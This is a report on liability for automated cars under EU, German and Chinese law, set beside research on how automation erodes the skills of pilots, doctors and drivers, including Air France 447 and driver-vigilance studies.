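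Cars already on the road stay under the 1985 rules. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original text, which had accidentally left out products placed on the market on 9 December 2026 itself. An update does not usually bring an old car under the new rules, but it might if it is a "substantial modification", because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new. Unless vehicle safety law has its own definition, an update qualifies only if it changes the car's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also affects the danger the car poses.

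Adding self-driving software to an ordinary car could qualify, but a carmaker that had planned and assessed the upgrade from the start might avoid the rule.

Claims also expire ten years after a product first goes on the market, and ordinary updates do not restart the period. If a carmaker places a car on the market in January 2027 and sends it a faulty update in December 2036, a pedestrian injured as a result has about a month left to sue. She might argue that the update is a separate product with its own ten years, but no court has decided this. The limit matters because the average car in the EU is about 12 years old. Counting from the date of the faulty update would make more sense.

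### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sued for negligence rather than for a defect. If a claimant proved certain kinds of carelessness, the court could have presumed that it caused the AI system's harmful output. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

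In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the withdrawal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that AI companies should be liable just as the maker of an exploding phone charger is. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already provides a full rulebook.

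Van Sparrentak's comparison is less persuasive for cars, because the Product Liability Directive already treats faulty driving software much like a faulty charger. But Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. The AI Act regulates safety and does not entitle an injured person to damages. It also leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle rules.

The withdrawn proposal would have helped victims most in claims against companies that use AI but don't make it. Suppose a fleet operator buys driverless taxis and ignores a warning not to run them in fog. If one of them hits somebody, the victim can still sue the operator for negligence, but without the proposal's help in proving causation.

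### Which countries have changed their laws

Member states must adopt the new rules by 9 December 2026. As of about August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December 2026.

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
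| Draft law prepared by August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some countries have probably made progress on implementing the directive since August, as the Netherlands and Slovakia were both aiming to adopt their laws in the autumn. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by the deadline, although it is not in the EU.

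If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, people injured there generally cannot use it to sue a company. If Spain is late, a pedestrian injured in Madrid would have to rely on existing Spanish law. The judge must interpret that law in line with the directive where its wording allows, which might be enough to treat a software update as a product. Reading in a presumption that the law does not contain would be much harder. The pedestrian could also sue the Spanish state for losses caused by the delay, but that would require a second lawsuit.

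## Germany and China: who answers during a Level 3 handover

The fallback driver in a Level 3 car may be watching a film when the takeover request arrives. During the handover, the software keeps steering while the driver looks up, works out what is wrong and reaches for the wheel. At 95 km/h, the car covers 264 metres in ten seconds, so it could crash before anyone has clearly taken charge.

In the United States, Greenberg Traurig expects both the manufacturer and the driver to face claims if the takeover request comes too late or the driver doesn't respond. Germany has had statutory rules for this situation since 2017. China published a draft law in August 2026 that would make carmakers responsible for some of what an automated car does, but it does not cover the handover.

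### Germany: the keeper pays first

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a car's keeper must compensate people harmed by the car's operation even if nobody was careless. The keeper is the person who has the use of the car and pays to run it, usually its owner. The main exception to this liability is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside. A software bug would not qualify because it is part of the risk of running the car.

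The driver is liable too, unless they can prove that they were not at fault. This matters at Level 3 because the 2017 amendments still treat the person who switches on the system as the driver. They may turn away from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to respond, and they must take over "without delay" in two situations:

- the system asks them to;
- they notice, or obviously ought to notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

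The second duty makes sense only for things a driver can notice without watching the road, such as the bang of a burst tyre or other drivers' horns. A driver who may lawfully watch a film can hardly be expected to notice a missing lane line. If a court read the duty more broadly, drivers would lose most of their permission to look away.

In 2021 Germany added rules for vehicles that need no driver within approved operating areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it gets stuck. The supervisor is not a driver, so the presumption of fault does not apply, and a victim who sues the supervisor has to prove carelessness.

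| Party | What it pays for | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Harm from the car's operation, even without fault | The victim proves only that the car's operation caused the harm |
| Driver | Harm from careless driving or from ignoring a takeover request | The driver must disprove fault |
| Technical supervisor | Harm from careless supervision, such as approving a dangerous manoeuvre | The victim must prove fault |
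| Manufacturer | Harm from a defective car or careless development | The victim, or an insurer seeking its money back, must prove the defect or carelessness |

The victim rarely has to choose between the keeper and the driver, because compulsory insurance covers both and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must also insure the technical supervisor. If an automated function caused the crash, the limit on the keeper's liability without fault doubles to €10 million for deaths and injuries.

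German law protects the person in the driving seat less than British law does. A car's keeper does not owe this compensation to someone who was operating the car, and the 2017 amendments make it hard for a Level 3 user to deny being the driver.

#### Getting the money back from the manufacturer

After paying, the insurer takes over the keeper's right to a contribution from the manufacturer. The insurer has to prove a defect or negligence, and the court then divides the loss mainly according to how far each side caused it. Because the same policy covers the driver, the insurer usually cannot recover from them, except in cases such as drunk driving.

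The Act helps with part of the proof. A Level 3 car must record the time and place of each change of control, takeover request and technical fault, and keep the data for six months, or three years after a crash. The insurer can use these records to show that the software was driving and that the human ignored a request for eight seconds. To establish why the software failed to recognise an obstacle, which the records can't do, the insurer may also need the disclosure rules in the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

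### China: the carmaker answers for traffic violations

China's legislature gave the revised Road Traffic Safety Law its first reading on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the public could comment until 26 September. Chinese laws usually go through three readings, and the second does not appear to have taken place by early December. The draft still leaves blank the date on which the law would take effect.

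Article 97 of China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law covers only traffic violations, such as running a red light, according to the unofficial English translation titled *Draft Revision*. The manufacturer or importer is responsible for a violation unless it proves that the autonomous function had nothing to do with it. Press reports have made the draft sound broader. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026), for example, reported that the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for an accident that happens while the autonomous function is on.

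The general rules still govern compensation. The compulsory insurer pays first, up to its limit. If two motor vehicles collide, the party at fault pays the rest. If a car hits a blameless pedestrian, "the motor vehicle party" pays, but the draft does not identify that party when software is driving. It could be the owner, the person in the seat or the carmaker. Manufacturers remain liable for defects under a separate article.

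The gap could be large, because China's compulsory policy currently pays at most 180,000 yuan for death or disability and 18,000 for medical costs. If a pedestrian's injuries cost 1 million yuan, at least 802,000 yuan falls on the undefined motor vehicle party. An owner might argue that looking away was allowed and cite a rule that caps the liability of a motor vehicle party without fault at 10% of the loss. A court should reject that argument if the pedestrian was blameless, because the same article makes the motor vehicle party pay in that case, but the draft would be better if it settled the point. The draft leaves the details of insurance for automated cars to the State Council, China's cabinet, which could raise the limits.

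Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, defends the new approach. He argues that it makes little sense to look for a driver's fault when a system is driving, according to *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, a report in the newspaper China Youth Daily (刘, 2026). That is a good argument for Article 97, but it applies equally to compensation, where the draft still relies on fault.

The penalties for violations would also be small if they matched those for human drivers, who mostly pay 50 to 200 yuan. The police ministry and other departments still have to write the procedure for carmakers. The draft would also let authorities take stronger action by suspending or banning a dangerous system and ordering a recall. Carmakers would have to prevent the system from switching on outside its operational design domain. The claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla* wanted a similar restriction on Autopilot. But the Chinese rule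 would not cover driver assistance, which stays under the ordinary rules. Xinhua put the share of passenger vehicles with Level 2 functions at 70.5% in 2026.

#### The earlier city rules

Shenzhen's rules, in force since August 2022, put far more responsibility on the driver. A Level 3 driver must sit in the driving seat, monitor the car and its surroundings, and take over immediately on request. If the car breaks a traffic rule or is at fault in a crash, the driver faces the penalty or pays the compensation, and can then pursue the manufacturer over a defect. These are in effect the duties of a Level 2 driver, and having to monitor the road leaves the driver little benefit from Level 3.

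Beijing's rules took effect in April 2025. The city government's earlier consultation draft, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）*, covered Level 3 and above and confined the cars to areas and roads the government chose. The national draft would give carmakers the same responsibility for violations across the country, although special economic zones such as Shenzhen have some power to vary national law.

### One crash under both regimes

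Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway at 95 km/h, and its user has fallen asleep. Roadworks have covered the lane lines, so the car issues a takeover request. The user does not respond, and the car continues at the same speed for ten seconds. This is normally the shortest wait that UN Regulation No 157, the international rule for such systems, allows before a car starts to stop itself. The car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but its software has not recognised a parked works van. Four seconds later, the car hits the van at 37 km/h and injures a road worker.

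| Time from request | What happens | Germany | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 seconds | The software drives while the user sleeps | The keeper is liable without fault; the user is already in breach by not staying alert | The carmaker answers for violations; no rule on whether the user may sleep |
| 0 seconds | The car asks the user to take over | The user must take over without delay | No mention of takeover requests |
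| 0 to 10 seconds | The car keeps driving | The user's fault becomes harder to deny with each second, but the Act sets no number | No grace period and no duty to respond; the carmaker still answers for violations |
| 10 seconds | The car starts to brake | The user is clearly in breach; the carmaker remains liable for a defective fallback | The carmaker answers if the function is still on; the user probably does if it has switched off |
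| 14 seconds | The car hits the van | The keeper's insurer pays the worker | The compulsory insurer pays up to its limit; who pays the rest is unclear |

In Germany, the worker's right to compensation from the keeper's insurer stays the same throughout the handover, but the share of the loss that the insurer can recover from the manufacturer changes. The insurer's lawyers would argue that the software missed the van and that the car would have stopped in time if it had started braking just over half a second earlier. The manufacturer would respond that an awake driver had ten seconds to prevent the collision. If the damages are €800,000 and a court attributes 60% of the loss to the defect, the insurer recovers €480,000.

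The ten seconds come from the UN regulation, and German law does not guarantee the driver that time. A driver who finishes an email before taking over at nine seconds may have waited too long. A driver who is awake but cannot retake control before a crash at two seconds is probably not at fault, and the manufacturer may be, because the Act requires the system to leave "sufficient" time. British law protects the user more, with immunity lasting until the transition demand expires. The German rule is more flexible but gives drivers less certainty, and judges must decide how quickly a distracted person should react. Researchers have measured distracted drivers' reaction times in driving simulators.

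#### When the system switches itself off

In China, responsibility could depend on whether the car's log shows that the autonomous function was on at impact. Article 95 treats an automated car as an ordinary car when this function is not activated. The carmaker is responsible for any violation if the function stays on until impact, but the sleeping user may count as the driver if it switches off at ten seconds and leaves only emergency braking. A carmaker could therefore reduce its liability by designing the system to switch off early, which a safety rule should discourage.

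One Chinese expert told Yicai Global that China's draft does not deal with systems that disengage moments before a crash. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the provisions, told Sixth Tone that liability during handovers is unresolved (*China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, 2026). He also warned that carmakers could tamper with a system after an accident, and said the rules on how long to keep data need clarifying. The draft lets police retrieve a car's data and requires the manufacturer to cooperate, but this is little help if the data no longer exists.

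Legislators could close most of this gap by treating the function as active until a human has taken control or the car has stopped safely. The carmaker would then gain nothing if the function switched off early. The draft would still need to define the user's duties, since a rule that made the carmaker liable for everything would give the user no legal reason to take over.

The human's criminal liability is also uncertain. In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, the legal scholar Pi Yong (皮) argues that, without special provisions, a person does not commit China's crime of causing a traffic accident by failing to take over, or by taking over when they can no longer change the outcome. He would make the producer responsible for safety throughout the car's use, with criminal liability for serious refusals to carry out that duty. The August draft creates no takeover duty, so the gap he describes remains. It does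 penalise drivers who cause an accident while watching videos, but it does not specify whether a Level 3 user counts as a driver.

#### A response that makes things worse

Now suppose the user wakes at six seconds, grabs the wheel and swerves into another car. The test for carelessness in German civil law is what a competent driver would do, so months without steering would not excuse the user, but a confusing or late request to take over would. Under the Chinese draft, switching the function off has probably made the user an ordinary driver.

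The draft requires manufacturers to train owners and managers in using the autonomous function and to supply manuals and videos on driving and emergencies. This could help a user recognise a takeover request. But the requirement does not cover a relative who borrows the car, and a lesson at purchase will not keep anyone in practice three years later.

### What carmakers promised, and who stayed

Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. It first worked in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. The company's position was that it would answer for a crash caused by a failure of its technology, but a driver who neglected their duties, for example by ignoring a takeover request, would answer for the consequences. Motoring journalists widely reported, without that condition, that Mercedes had accepted legal responsibility whenever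 the system was on.

The promise would resolve little in the roadworks crash, because both conditions apply. It also adds little for a German victim, because the keeper's insurer pays anyway and product liability law already covers defects. It could be worth more to an American driver facing a lawsuit, but only if a court treated a statement to journalists as binding.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. BMW had offered a similar system in its 7 Series since 2024, but press reports in 2026 described the company as pulling back for much the same reasons. Stellantis had shelved its system in 2025 over cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. Audi abandoned the Level 3 feature it had announced for the A8 in 2020 without ever activating it, after waiting for approval rules that came too late for that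 model.

Other companies are entering the Level 3 market. In December 2025 Chinese regulators approved Level 3 models from Changan and from BAIC's Arcfox brand for designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing, initially for use by fleet companies. General Motors plans to offer eyes-off driving in the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028.

Greenberg Traurig says liability risk led some carmakers, which it doesn't name, to retreat from Level 3. Mercedes and Stellantis gave commercial reasons, but the two explanations overlap. A Level 3 system needs costly backup sensors, brakes and steering partly because the company can't count on a human to step in, and buyers can look away only on certain roads at limited speeds. A good Level 2 system works in more places and leaves the human responsible for watching the road. The verdict in *Benavides* made choosing Level 2 riskier for carmakers.

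## What automation did to pilots' flying skills

Airline pilots faced the fallback driver's problem decades before drivers did. An autopilot flies most of the route and disconnects when it meets something it can't handle, sometimes leaving the controls to a pilot who has flown little by hand that month. Research on pilots gives some idea of what may happen to drivers, although pilots get far more training.

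### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argues that designers may automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable. They still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, as well as watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

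Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If the computer was installed because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator also can't check its decisions as it makes them.

Taking over from automation depends on skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice, and may not know whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people remember best what they use often.

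The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was impractical, time in a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought the machine itself had to respond reliably. She thought a machine that couldn't do this should not be built if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

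### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had already suggested that some skills last longer than others. They trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still control the aircraft well but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

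Airline pilots still fly, but automation does parts of the job for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the effect on 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours. Each used a full simulator at a NASA research centre to fly into an airport that most of them did not know. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out orders but never pointed out a problem or suggested a solution.

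In the test of hand-flying skills, the pilots flew an arrival with the autopilot on, then by hand with guidance bars on the screen, then by hand without the bars. They missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the bars and 15% by hand without them. These differences were not statistically significant, and the pilots hardly ever strayed off course. They had more trouble climbing away from an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the aids off, so Casner and colleagues reasonably described these skills as rusty but largely intact.

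The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step. All 16 had trained thoroughly on beacons, but none still practised with them. Fifteen reached the beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum height. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

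The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly switched off the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
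| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning at least once |

Seven of the pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who daydream may also just be less careful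 in general.

The experiment's main weakness is that it tested each pilot only once. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as showing "major declines in cognitive skills", but with no earlier scores or comparison group, the experiment shows that these skills were weak without measuring a decline. Lost practice is still the most likely explanation, because the pilots had once trained in these tasks and the 1971 experiment, which did test people twice, found the same pattern. Both results also qualify Bainbridge's argument, since the physical skills she expected to deteriorate held up fairly well.

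### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected.

The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots still had a flyable aircraft. They could probably have kept it safe by holding the nose and engine thrust steady, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. Within a minute, the aircraft had climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and come close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

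The official accident report listed the lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing factor. The co-pilots had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet and when they were expecting the warning.

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022) calls skill degradation "a key factor" in the crash, a stronger claim than the investigators made. Nobody had taught the co-pilots to fly by hand at cruising altitude, so they could hardly have lost that skill. They also had little chance to learn it on the job, because autopilots do nearly all the flying at that height. The crash is better evidence of the other form of deskilling, in which people never acquire a skill.

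Even that is uncertain, because the cockpit instruments and warnings were also misleading. No message told the crew that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so correctly lowering the nose could start it again. The guidance bars came and went, and may have encouraged the co-pilot to pull up. Surprise and poor communication made things worse, and a well-practised crew might have failed too. In Casner's simulator, however, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, despite having spent most of their careers in automated aircraft. They may have been readier for trouble because they knew they were in an experiment.

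In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash and fined each the maximum of €225,000, three years after a lower court had acquitted them (DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). The judges did not rule out pilot error, but they considered the crew insufficiently prepared and found Air France guilty of failing to provide training (Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*). Both companies said they would appeal.

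In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the pilots of Flight 447 were dead and could not be prosecuted. But the French ruling shows that a court can treat a person's poor response as the result of a company's failure to prepare them.

### Making pilots practise

After the crash, Air France gave its Airbus pilots extra simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flight and stall warnings. The investigators asked Europe's aviation regulator to require regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude.

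In 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to include hand flying in normal flights and in training. According to Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, government auditors found three years later that the FAA could not easily tell how often pilots flew by hand. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, two things the crew of Flight 447 failed to do.

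An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Rules like this are easy to check but cover only part of the job. One of the co-pilots on Flight 447 had flown the outbound leg to meet a similar requirement, but that did not prepare him for a stall at 38,000 feet.

Some evidence suggests that recent practice helps pilots fly manually. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. But pilots on short routes, who land more often, may also differ from long-haul pilots in other ways.

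Gan and Gan use an economic model to explain why a sensible organisation might let practice lapse. In their example, which uses invented figures, staff check work with the help of an automated checker. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it stops paying for routine practice, so it catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, it catches 86.8% normally and 75.0% after a failure. Expected costs are still lower with the better checker. Better automation gives companies less reason to pay for practice, so regulators probably have to require it if they want people to be able to cope on their own.

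### Doctors working without their AI

A study of colonoscopy provides the before-and-after comparison that Casner's experiment lacked. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at several clinics found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced such software, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards.

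Gan and Gan caution that an observational study like this can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patients or other conditions. The doctors examined different people before and after, and the second group may have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors who had grown used to the software may also have searched less carefully without it, a problem of attention that might pass quickly. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them examine the same recordings unaided.

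Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to erode skill more than autopilots do, because AI assistants take over recognition and judgement as well as routine control. They also suggest that experts may not notice the loss, since these experts still do the job every day and get good results with the software's help. Their paper is theoretical, and in 2024 they knew of no research that had tested the idea. The idea is relevant to cars because driving software also recognises hazards and decides how to respond, and because a person who commutes in an automated car every day could easily feel like a practised driver.

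### From the cockpit to the car

The most obvious difference between pilots and drivers is how long they have to respond to a failure. A crew at cruising altitude usually has minutes to work out what is wrong, although the crew of Flight 447 had less than a minute before their mistakes became very hard to correct. A Level 3 driver may have ten seconds. Bainbridge advised relying on the machine for failures that leave so little time. Level 3 automation only partly does this, because the driver must still handle sudden faults such as a burst tyre.

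Pilots also have an employer that trains them, a regulator that makes them return to the simulator, and usually a colleague in the next seat. Private drivers have none of these, and few take another driving test. The French court could blame Air France for poor training because training its pilots was the airline's job, but it is much less clear who is responsible for keeping a car owner in practice.

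Drivers have some advantages over pilots. Level 3 systems work in so few places that their owners still do plenty of ordinary driving, whereas a long-haul pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight. Many handovers also require only simple actions such as braking or staying in lane. If the pattern in Casner's results holds for cars, drivers should keep those skills fairly well but lose more of their ability to anticipate hazards and judge what other traffic will do. Testing this prediction would require studies of drivers.

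New drivers may be at greater risk. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring result for hand skills assumes thorough initial training, and all 16 of their pilots had learned to fly by hand without the autopilot or guidance bars. Bainbridge raised a similar worry in 1983, writing that automated plants run by former manual operators relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

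## Do drivers lose skill when cars drive for them?

Nobody has established whether people drive worse after years of letting a car drive for them. Researchers have mostly studied how well drivers pay attention while the automation is on, and how they drive in the minutes after it switches off. Poor results on either are bad for safety but don't show that drivers have lost skill, because a distracted driver may be as skilled as ever. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test people's unaided driving after months or years of automation, but so far they have mainly interviewed drivers.

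### Attention while the car drives

At Macquarie University in Sydney, George Nasser and colleagues had volunteers cover about six kilometres in a driving simulator, in automated and non-automated modes. The volunteers rated their own awareness of the situation, and the researchers measured how far the car travelled before drivers reacted to a hazard. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports that people felt more aware when the car was driving but took longer to recognise both hazards they could have anticipated, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign.

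Downes's article, published by the university, doesn't give the number of drivers or the length of the delay, so it is hard to say how dangerous the effect is. The effect can't be deskilling, because six kilometres is too short a distance for drivers to lose their skill. They were out of the loop. Interviews also need to be treated with care, because the drivers felt more aware while performing worse.

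*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* describes a simulated drive in which people watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes while the car drove. As time went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the watching demanding and stressful, so they were not simply relaxing.

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a month-long trial on real roads by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. IIHS later found errors in how its staff had coded the Volvo videos and recalculated the results. It also dropped the data from ten people who had driven a Land Rover, because those videos had not gone through the same checks.

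In the corrected results, the Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. How often they took their hands off after a month depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 0.5% to 8.5% of the time and a rise from 5% to 85% are both 17-fold increases. With only ten drivers, one or two careless people could also greatly influence the result.

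A follow-up study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), compared the first and last two weeks of a four-week trial for groups of 10, 10 and 9 people using the same Volvo system. Two groups became more distracted in the last two weeks. The third was highly distracted from the start, possibly because its members drove a lot on roads where the system works well.

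#### Compared with what?

The most careful road trial, *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023), found less cause for concern. The researchers gave a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks to 30 Utah commuters who had never used such a system. They told the drivers to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day a week and let them decide on the other days. The team coded 297 hours of motorway video.

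When the automation was on, drivers looked more tired and texted more than when they had chosen to drive manually. But they looked no more tired, and did not text significantly more, than on days when they had to drive manually. Listening to the radio was the only activity that clearly increased in both comparisons. The two comparisons probably differ because people switched the automation off in heavy traffic or bad weather, when few drivers would text anyway. A study that compares automated driving only with manual driving by choice will therefore make automation look worse than it is.

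The Utah drivers did become more relaxed over time. Those who got warnings from the car, mostly for not holding the wheel, got them more often as the weeks passed. The rate varied from almost none to nearly two a minute. They also used their phones more, but this happened with and without automation, perhaps because they had got used to the borrowed car. Familiarity with the car may also explain part of the increase in the Volvo trials, but it can't explain all of it, because by the second fortnight Reagan's drivers were more distracted with the system on than when driving manually.

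Cooper and colleagues warn that 30 people may not be representative, that the cameras may have made them behave better, and that eight weeks may be too short to show long-term effects.

The same drivers also took part in test sessions before and after the weeks of commuting. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) summarises the results. Researchers timed how quickly the drivers responded to a signal on two stretches of highway, with and without automation. A slower response suggests that driving is taking up more of a person's attention. At first, supervising the automation took more effort than driving without it. After six to eight weeks, supervising took less effort than it had at first, at least on the easier road.

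These sessions came close to testing whether drivers lose skill, because the same people drove manually before and after weeks of using automation. But the researchers measured the drivers' mental effort, not how well they handled the car or anticipated hazards.

### Driving just after the automation switches off

Some effects of automation continue after the driver takes over. In a German simulator experiment, 19 people followed another car for 12 kilometres, spent 33 kilometres in an automated convoy at 100 km/h, 8 metres behind the car in front, and then drove another 12 kilometres themselves. The average gap they left fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy to 2.1 seconds afterwards, a difference of about 17 metres at 100 km/h, and some drivers came within half a second of the car in front.

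A second group of 22 people drove the whole route manually and did not start following more closely, so boredom or tiredness probably doesn't explain the change. The convoy drivers may have become used to seeing a vehicle close ahead, or learned that nothing bad happened at 8 metres. They had hardly lost the skill of keeping their distance, since they returned to the gap they had kept just before the convoy within about ten kilometres, or six minutes.

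The convoy drivers also wandered more within their lane afterwards, but the manual group's steering deteriorated too, so the long simulator session is a more likely cause than the automation. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers added the manual group later and tested it at another university. Ordinary adaptive cruise control keeps a much longer gap than 8 metres, so its aftereffect may be smaller.

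*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Miller and Boyle in which people who had used lane-keeping assistance continued to take long glances away from the road after returning to manual control. This is dangerous because the car no longer corrects any drift while they look away. The paper later cites the same experiment as evidence that manual control skills decline. However, long glances are better described as a bad habit, because a driver who takes them can still steer well when looking at the road.

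The Center for Automotive Research's *Impact of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Driver Skills* makes the more cautious claim that prolonged use of automation "may" cause a loss of skill. It also reports that people who resume driving after a period of automation do worse than people who have been driving all along.

Even a temporary effect can continue after the handover. In another experiment, drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking control to return to normal driving. A fallback driver who takes the wheel nine seconds after a takeover request could still not be driving normally 20 seconds after that, when the law may already treat them as an ordinary driver.

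### Ability after months or years

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers aged 19 to 78 by telephone for about an hour each. The participants had owned or used their current cars for 2.3 years on average. Those who thought they had lost skill talked mostly about parking. One participant's wife could no longer reverse park properly when a garage lent her a car without a reversing camera. Another participant nearly backed their son's car into a pole because they had forgotten it had no parking sensors.

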